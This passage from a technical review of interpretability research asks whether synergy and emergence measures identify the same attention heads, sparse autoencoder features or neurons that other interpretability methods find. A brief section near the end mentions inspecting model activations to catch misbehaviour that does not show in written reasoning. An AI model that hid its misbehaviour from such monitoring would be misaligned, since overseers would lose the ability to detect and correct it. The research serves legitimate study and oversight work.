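With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, the results did not differ significantly between the three choices of heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any heads can support, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the two experiments also used different training data, and the researchers did not measure how much the models memorised.

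### Were the comparisons fair?

The random heads came from the whole network, while the synergistic heads came mostly from the middle layers, so the experiments can't separate the effect of being synergistic from the effect of being in the middle. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which removing middle layers did little harm, which would make the damage they found more surprising, and others in which those layers were important for generalisation.

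The comparisons were not matched for output size either. ΦID does not depend on a head's average output size, but the heads it favours might still have larger outputs, and removing a large output disturbs later layers more. A stricter control would use heads with similar average output sizes, taking as many from each layer as the core has. It would need no more computation than the existing random controls.

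A few very important heads could also account for most of the damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier ablation studies and reports that a few heads are critical while most are dispensable. If a few critical heads happen to be in the core, the result for the whole 25% would reveal little about the core's other heads.

### Which heads are they?

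Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the core by its layers and do not match its heads to any known type. Two candidates are induction heads and retrieval heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked induction heads to a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Retrieval heads find relevant information in a long text. No published study seems to have checked whether the core contains more of either type than chance would predict.

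There is some indirect evidence that retrieval heads overlap with the synergistic core. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) identifies heads that retrieve information in models that handle both images and text. Most of them lie between layers 13 and 24, and masking the highest-ranked ones damages reasoning much more than masking the lowest-ranked ones. This resembles the synergistic core in position and effect, but position alone can produce considerable overlap. For example, if a core of a quarter of all heads and a set of 20 retrieval heads both lay entirely in the middle half of the layers, they would share ten heads on average even if they were otherwise unrelated. Random draws from the whole network would share only five.

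The core is also much larger than most circuits. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect on how models continue abstract patterns such as ABA, and about 90% of heads scored close to zero. A core that contains a quarter or half of all heads could include an entire circuit of this kind just because the core is so large.

Known types of head might even be easier to find among the redundant pairs. Several induction heads should become active where text repeats, so their output sizes should rise and fall together. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the strongest redundant pairs form distinct modules, while the synergistic pairs form a more efficiently connected network. Future work could check whether those modules correspond to families of heads with the same function.

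Causal head gating allows a more general comparison. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Llama 3 models in *Causal Head Gating*. The method multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers to improve performance on a task. Nam and colleagues do this twice, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them. A head that stays active under pressure to remove it helps with the task, and a head that stays suppressed under pressure to keep it hurts performance. Heads that follow the pressure both times are irrelevant to the task.

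By this test, 52.6% of heads help with mathematics, 27.4% with common-sense questions and 25.6% with syntax. Mathematics is a poor task for testing whether synergy selects the right heads, because even a perfect selection could contain only about 1.9 times as many helpful heads as a random one, compared with 3.9 times for syntax. But the syntax results are much less stable. Across ten fits on the same model, at most 1.5% of heads helped with syntax every time, compared with 18% to 38% for mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that several different sets of heads can do the same job, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Any comparison with the synergy ranking would need to average over many fits.

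### Later rankings

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same two ΦID terms and the same measure of output size, but subtracted the average redundancy from the average synergy without ranking them first. For the two unconnected heads above, their score is 2m − 2k, so it is highest for heads that are steady and unlike the others. They calculated it from Qwen3-8B's answers to ten school mathematics questions and again found the highest scores in the middle layers.

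They also removed heads in order of score from another model, Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy fell most when they removed the most synergistic heads first, least when they removed the most redundant first, and by an amount in between when the order was random. They left out the first and last layers, which removes one possible bias, but they still drew the random heads from all the remaining layers. This is useful independent support for the original ablations, but it has the same weakness.

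Zhang and colleagues then looked for evidence of abstraction in the middle layers. They wrote the same patterns in two vocabularies, so that ABBA became "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. It was most accurate in the middle layers. But each layer's contribution includes its feed-forward block as well as its heads, so this doesn't show that the synergistic heads represent the patterns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions do not fully specify the algorithm these components implement.

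Their results also depended on which parts of the network they scored. When they scored only the feed-forward blocks, synergy grew gradually with depth, and a sharper peak in the middle layers appeared only when they included attention. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the most synergistic region began earlier in the network.

Other studies use the word "synergy" for different quantities. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, examined models that answer questions about images. They replaced the image, the text or both with noise and measured how much each head's output changed. They call a head a "synergy head" if it depends on both inputs but not strongly on either one. A head that only added some image information to some text information would qualify, even if it had no synergy in the PID sense. Qin and colleagues note that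 their synergy score is not a true measure of synergy, and they mostly classify heads by the separate image and text scores.

Their work does include a useful intervention. When models described things that weren't in an image, the balance between image and text in these heads had shifted, and restoring it reduced these errors. They also found that heads change type as a model generates different kinds of token. Averaging over 100 tokens, as the synergistic core study did, would hide these changes.

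Bouchaffra's finding that triples of heads in early layers are redundant also seems to fit the layer pattern, but that finding is probably due to the small number of samples.

### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic core as their main example from inside language models. They argue that anyone who calls an AI system's behaviour emergent should have to show that the system's parts carry synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This would replace loose talk of a whole exceeding its parts with a claim that experiments could contradict.

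They also argue that PID complements causal abstraction. Causal abstraction identifies macrovariables, while PID classifies how variables combine to give information about a target. In the equality network, for example, once distributed alignment search had found w and x, PID could classify the information in them as synergistic.

The synergistic core does not fully meet their standard. The target in ΦID is the next output sizes of the same two heads, which are not a task outcome. The experiments on MATH do measure a task outcome, but they show only that the heads affect it, and a head can do that without carrying any synergistic information about the answer.

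Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine the parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure. They ask researchers to justify these choices and repeat their analyses with alternatives. In an appendix, they calculate the synergy of the AND gate as the most information a variable could carry about the output while carrying none about either input alone. The best such variable indicates whether the inputs differ, and it carries 0.311 bits about the output. The two measures described earlier gave 0.189 and 0.5 bits.

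They also propose five conjectures, each with a test that could refute it:

- Grokking is a sudden shift from redundancy to synergy. The networks that Clauw and colleagues studied support this only in part, because synergy was falling while test accuracy climbed.
- Models fail on tasks that require them to combine several separate clues, even when people find those tasks easy. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.
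- Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, need less synergy each time they process a token.
- Models do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages because this disrupts their access to synergistic information.
- Text that requires a model to track what other people believe increases synergy in the core but not in the outer layers.

The suggested test of the conjecture about reasoning models is to compare their synergy-redundancy ranks with those of base models. But this rank averages zero across all heads in every model, because the synergy and redundancy rankings use the same set of positions. Researchers would have to compare the raw synergy values instead.

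The conjecture about beliefs is the most direct link to interpretability. Riedl and Rosas cite a study that used causal abstraction to examine how language models track beliefs. It found that models keep each person's beliefs separate by default and use particular heads to integrate them when necessary. If those heads ranked higher in synergy than others in the same layers, the measure would have picked out components whose function researchers had established independently.

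The main objection to these rankings is that they don't show what a head computes. A head that copies names and a head that tracks quotation marks could have the same rank. Riedl and Rosas concede part of this, advising researchers to treat PID terms as descriptions of behaviour and to support claims about mechanisms with ablations or explicit models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using synergy to guide the search for circuits, by calculating it for individual tokens to find when and where heads combine information on a particular prompt. That would be valuable if it led researchers to circuits faster than starting with the middle layers, or with the heads whose removal does the most damage.

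### The verdict for synergistic heads

There are no variables to compare, because the ranking assigns each head a number and does not return a macrovariable.

No one has tested whether interpretability methods would pick out the same components. The most promising comparisons are with retrieval heads, heads that integrate beliefs, and heads that causal head gating identifies as helpful. Each comparison would need random heads from the same layers as a baseline.

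In two separate studies, damaging the most synergistic heads harmed models more than damaging random heads. Neither study compared this with the harm from removing a circuit or a known type of head, so the evidence shows that the synergistic heads matter, but not that damaging them has the same effect as removing those components.

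## Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers who rank attention heads by synergy take the heads as given, because the architecture defines them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns parts, called features, from a network's activations, and many interpretability researchers would hope an emergence measure could find these features. No published study seems to have tested whether one does. A calculation with two neurons answers part of this question, but the rest depends on whether SAE features are a good standard of comparison.

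### How an SAE defines a feature

An SAE's encoder turns a vector of activations x into a strength zᵢ for each dictionary entry i, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the usual equations:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ·dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector wᵢ holds the encoder's weights for entry i, dᵢ is the entry's direction in activation space, and b and cᵢ are learned offsets. In the original design, training minimises

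‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Each dᵢ has a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active entries.

To measure a feature, researchers run text through the network and record zᵢ at each token. A language model then describes the passages where zᵢ is high, and another model uses the description to predict zᵢ on held-out passages. To intervene on the feature, researchers add or subtract a multiple of dᵢ.

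Each zᵢ is a macrovariable, because the encoder coarse-grains many units into that one number. The dictionary as a whole is not a coarser description, since it usually has many more entries than the activations have dimensions. Whether a single feature is an *emergent* macrovariable of its neurons depends on how the neurons store it.

### Two bits in two neurons

Let f and g be independent bits, each equal to 1 half the time. Two neurons can store f in several ways:

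| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy | How to read f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | f | f | 1 | 0 | 0 | Either neuron |
| Clean | f | g | 0 | 1 | 0 | Neuron 1 |
| Mixed | f + g | g | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
| XOR | f XOR g | g | 0 | 0 | 1 | No single SAE entry |

*Information about f in bits, with redundancy taken as the smaller single-neuron information.*

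In the mixed code, neuron 1 is 0 or 2 half the time, which determines f. The other half of the time it is 1, and both values of f are equally likely. Neuron 1 therefore gives 0.5 bits about f. Neuron 2 encodes only g and gives no information about f, so there is no redundancy. The two neurons together give the full bit, so the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

An SAE can recover f from both the duplicate code and the mixed code. The mixed activations are f·(1, 0) + g·(1, 1), so a dictionary with those two directions reconstructs them exactly, and the encoder reads f by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. In the duplicate code, it can average the two neurons. Both methods give the same bit on every input, but the synergy is 0.5 bits in the mixed code and zero in the duplicate code, because synergy depends on how the neurons encode f.

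Synergy also doesn't measure how hard a feature is to read. Suppose g in the mixed code takes ten equally likely values, from 0 to 9. Neuron 1 then determines f only when the sum is 0 or 10, which happens one time in ten, so synergy rises to 0.9 bits. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 still recovers f perfectly. The XOR code has only slightly more synergy, at 1 bit, yet no single SAE entry can represent f in it. The bit f is 1 for activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weighted sum of the neurons, added up over each pair of activations, gives the same total for both pairs, so no cut-off can separate them.

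EI depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. If the output depends on f alone, EI is 1 bit for both the four activation patterns of the mixed code and the grouping by f. Only normalised EI is higher for the grouping. If the output contains both bits, EI is highest when all four patterns are kept separate, so neither f nor g appears as a variable.

In the mixed code, which neurons hold f depends on whether one goes by the encoder or the decoder. The encoder reads both neurons, but f's decoder direction, (1, 0), involves only neuron 1. Anyone comparing SAE features with synergy scores for neurons would have to choose between them.

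### Superposition can occur without synergy

The mixed code isn't superposition, even though neuron 1 responds to two unrelated things. Superposition, which Anthropic (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, requires more features than dimensions, and here two features share two neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other ways that neurons can respond to several things without superposition, such as perpendicular feature directions that don't line up with the neurons.

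Features can also be spread across neurons without synergy. Suppose two neurons store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and at most one feature is active at a time. Neuron 1 equals 1 only when feature 1 is active. Neuron 2 equals 0.87 only for feature 2 and −0.87 only for feature 3. One neuron is therefore enough to detect each feature, and synergy is zero for all three. Synergy appears once features are active together. If features 2 and 3 are both active, neuron 2 is 0, as it is when no feature is active, so neuron 1 is needed to tell the two cases apart.

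Superposition works best when features are rarely active at the same time, which is also when it produces the least synergy. A search for synergistic groups of neurons could therefore miss the features that sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

### How many neurons does it take?

PID can also be applied to a whole layer. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses it to measure how many neurons one has to observe at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct answer. For each term in the decomposition, m is the smallest number of neurons that reveal it, which is 1 for unique or redundant information and 2 for the synergy of a pair. Representational complexity, C, is the average of m, weighted by the size of the terms. For two neurons, C is 1 plus the synergistic share of the information.

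They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Three of the hidden layers had only five neurons, because the decomposition has 7,579 terms for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. They also restricted each neuron to a few activation levels, because in an ordinary network nearly every input produces its own activation pattern. Every layer then carries the same information about the label, so comparing layers would be meaningless.

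Over 20 runs, complexity fell during training and from each small layer to the next. In networks that classify photographs, it ended close to the minimum of 1, so single neurons gave nearly all the information about the class. The format of the output doesn't fully explain this, because when the output was a binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46, the complexity of the hidden layers still fell below that value.

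It doesn't follow that training makes neurons more legible, as the example of the two bits shows. The next table gives C for the clean and mixed codes under two redundancy measures. One is shared exclusions, which Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues used. It is based on the possibilities that the observations jointly rule out, and it can be negative.

| Label to predict | Redundancy measure | Clean code (f, g) | Mixed code (f + g, g) |
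|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | Smaller of the two | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Both bits | Shared exclusions | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| f only | Smaller of the two | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| f only | Shared exclusions | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The mixed code counts as simpler in three of the four rows, because a neuron with three levels carries more information on its own. The score favours the code a person would find easier to read only when someone has already named f as the target and chosen the right redundancy measure. The study used class labels as its target, so it does not link synergy to features found by other means.

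For larger layers, the paper advises merging neurons into groups, which gives upper and lower bounds on a layer's complexity, rather than sampling a few neurons, which gives neither. A sample misses any synergy that involves more neurons than it contains, and information that looks synergistic within the sample may be available from a single neuron outside it. Both problems apply to synergy computed for pairs of attention heads, so they also matter for the rankings of heads.

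### Do SAE features interact?

Synergy can also arise between features, when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this by intervention. For each prompt they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed them in many random combinations, and recorded a score such as the model's preference for the right name in the IOI task. They fitted an additive model to these scores, which sums the features' separate effects. Whatever this sum cannot explain must come from interactions. For a pair of features, the interaction is, apart from its sign, the double difference that Aghilar and colleagues used to score pairs of heads.

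As a control, they rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, while keeping their sum the same. Interactions accounted for a smaller share of the variation with the SAE's own features than with the rotated directions in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share was 2% for the features and 12% for the rotated directions. The rotated edits have the same average squared size as the originals, so the gap doesn't come from larger edits. It could come partly from the fact that removing an arbitrary mixture of features may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

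This is the closest thing to a measured link between synergy and interpretability, and the link is negative. SAEs learn directions whose effects are nearly additive, while a search for synergy would favour directions whose effects are not. However, the measure also counts redundancy as interaction, so it does not isolate synergy.

The features are not fully independent. In all 18 settings, accounting for interactions between pairs of features improved the prediction of which untested combinations would have the largest effects. In an experiment that steered a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues also mention polynomial SAEs, whose decoder includes terms for combinations of features. This decoder could rebuild the XOR code from f and g, but a standard encoder still couldn't read f.

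### Are SAE features the right yardstick?

A comparison with SAE features assumes that a model has a definite set of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that SAEs don't decompose a model's activity in a unique way.

The clean code shows how this can happen. An SAE with two entries learns f and g, and its average penalty is 1. An SAE with three entries can use them for "f without g", "g without f" and "both". It still reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its average penalty is only 0.85. When f and g are both present, the single entry for "both" adds 1.41 to the penalty, whereas two separate entries would add 2. The wider SAE therefore does better on the training objective, but its dictionary no longer contains f, even though f has its own neuron.

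Retraining causes a similar problem, since Hu and colleagues report that individual features may be unstable across independently trained SAEs, although the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. The EI solution for linear systems also provides only a subspace. The two approaches might therefore agree on subspaces even where neither gives a stable set of variables within them, as with the groups of SAE entries that represented belief states.

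In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) studied the effect of increasing the dictionary size of SAEs for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

| | 16,384 entries | 1,048,576 entries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that fire on more than 1 token in 10,000 | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Causally active entries | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

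An entry counts as causally active if its attribution patching score exceeds a fixed threshold. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate how much the model's output would change if the entry's activity changed. The researchers set the threshold so that exactly 2% of the smallest dictionary would pass, so the count of 328 follows from their choice and only its growth is a finding.

Most of the extra entries in wider dictionaries probably do have little effect, although feature splitting could explain some of the shortfall. The score is an average over text, so if a wide dictionary splits one feature into two entries that each fire half as often, both could fall below the threshold. However, the effective number of entries that share the total score, which doesn't depend on a threshold, stayed near 280 at every width, and splitting features evenly would have raised it. The scores agreed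 well with exact patching (a correlation of 0.84) but poorly with ablation (0.36 when setting entries to zero, and 0.19 when setting them to their average), so which entries count as "causally active" depends on the kind of intervention, as circuit membership did in GPT-2.

An emergence measure that selected 300 of the million entries could therefore be doing well or badly, depending on whether we compared its selection with all the entries that fire or only with those that matter. Restricting the comparison to the most prominent entries would not help, because Zhang and Wang found across hundreds of SAEs that the features accounting for the largest share of activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest and duplicated one another more.

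### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that look interpretable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects this and similar results for neural networks, and takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

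A random network still maps different words to different activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words or groups of words. These features reflect the text rather than anything the network learned in training.

The paper's demonstration used 300 film-review sentences and a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this from the activations better than chance. A standard correction should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, so measuring how much training adds requires running the same analysis on a trained network and a random one.

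The paper attributes the problem with SAEs to underspecification, meaning that many dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well. The three-entry SAE is an example. Causal methods such as ablation are affected more by overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. This resembles redundancy between parallel attention heads.

Random networks are a useful baseline for emergence measures too, since synergy between neurons can also come from the statistics of the text. Any overlap between SAE features and synergistic groups in a trained network might be just as large in a random one. A fair comparison would therefore measure the overlap in both, and in partly trained checkpoints, which the paper recommends as another baseline.

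### Are the neurons already the features?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), an influential report on SAEs, started from the premise that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this premise was largely mistaken. He had helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects.

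His argument starts with image models, where he and Chris Olah had published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. This became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says that the network was not storing the car feature in those neurons, because no later part of the network recovers it from them. He attributes the muddled last layer of the same model, InceptionV1, to an architecture that trained its deep layers badly. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and data, he finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

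For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that grow by association, such as one that detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". He concedes that the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

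*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, provides firmer evidence for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few expert subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, and similar passages on which the neuron doesn't fire would be a harder test.

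Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. The two prompts seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

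This way of judging a neuron resembles how EI groups states. EI merges states that have the same effects, so it would merge the two "John" contexts if the target were the next word. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so having the same effects would not lead it to merge them. Interpretability methods that judge neurons by their effects may therefore match EI better than SAE features do, although nobody seems to have made the comparison.

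### Replies to the argument

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. The pseudonymous researchers held the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the three other families of models without experts.

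They raise two further doubts about the original measurement. It left the model's always-active shared expert untouched, and when they included it, the share of active neurons that the rule keeps rose from about 8% to 18%. In two other models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the network sorts tokens among its experts. They have not yet run that check on the model Goodfire studied.

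These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse more than the claim that they are legible, since a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear function. The researchers plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

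Neurons have also had only partial success in practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. In detection, they beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What would change if neurons are legible

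If Cammarata is right, the micro-units of an emergence analysis may already be the features. The mixed code would be rare, so synergy between neurons would mostly be synergy between features. One could then compare the two approaches without deciding how to assign each SAE direction to neurons. A high synergy score would identify neurons that work together, such as the several related neurons that models use to recall a fact, according to Shone and Dunlap.

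Cammarata's car neurons suggest a more direct test of causal emergence. If one neuron in a small network plays the same role as several more specific neurons in a large one, the small network provides a coarse-graining of the large one. Researchers could test whether the grouping with the highest effective information (EI) merges the same car neurons. The small network's training would determine the coarse-graining independently of EI, so no one would have to propose the variable.

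The calculations would still be hard even if individual neurons were interpretable, because a full PID can handle only about five neurons and the larger models need hundreds of thousands per token. Interpretable neurons also would not affect the rankings of attention heads, since the argument concerns neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which the study of the synergistic core did not include.

Whoever turns out to be right about neurons, a test of whether synergy tracks interpretability could use both kinds of unit:

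1. Take one feed-forward layer of an open model that has both an SAE and written descriptions of its neurons.
2. For each SAE entry, merge the layer's neurons into a few groups and estimate the representational complexity of the code, with the target being whether the entry is active.
3. Check whether entries with low complexity have descriptions that predict their activity better.
4. Repeat the analysis with random directions in place of SAE entries, and with a randomly initialised network.

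Grouping the neurons is the hard step, because a thousand neurons have too many joint states to count, and any summary of them would lose information. If easily described entries turned out to need few neurons, that would support Cammarata's view. If ease of description were unrelated to the number of neurons needed, that would support the conclusion from the two-bit example that synergy and legibility are separate.

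### A change of priorities

Some of the groups that developed these methods have turned to other work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to inspect activations to catch misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

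Monitoring a behaviour requires a variable that predicts it, but not a complete list of features. This makes macrovariables more attractive and a full SAE dictionary less important as a standard. However, EI requires a target, and nobody has yet observed some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most.

### The verdict for SAE features

SAEs and emergence measures pick out the same variables only under special conditions. In the two-neuron example, an SAE recovers f from codes with very different synergy, and normalised EI selects f only if the output depends on f alone. No study has compared the features of a language model's SAE with variables that maximise an emergence measure.

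No one has tested whether emergence measures and SAEs pick out the same components, either. An SAE's encoder and decoder can assign the same feature to different neurons, so the result would depend on whether researchers used the encoder or the decoder. This problem would not arise if individual neurons were interpretable.

Evidence from removal experiments suggests that synergy measures and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pick out different parts of a network. Removing several SAE features together changes behaviour by nearly the sum of their separate effects, and this holds less well for rotated mixtures of the features. A search for synergy would instead favour parts whose combined effect differs from that sum. Nobody has yet compared the effects of removing a layer's most synergistic neurons and removing its causally active SAE features in the same model.
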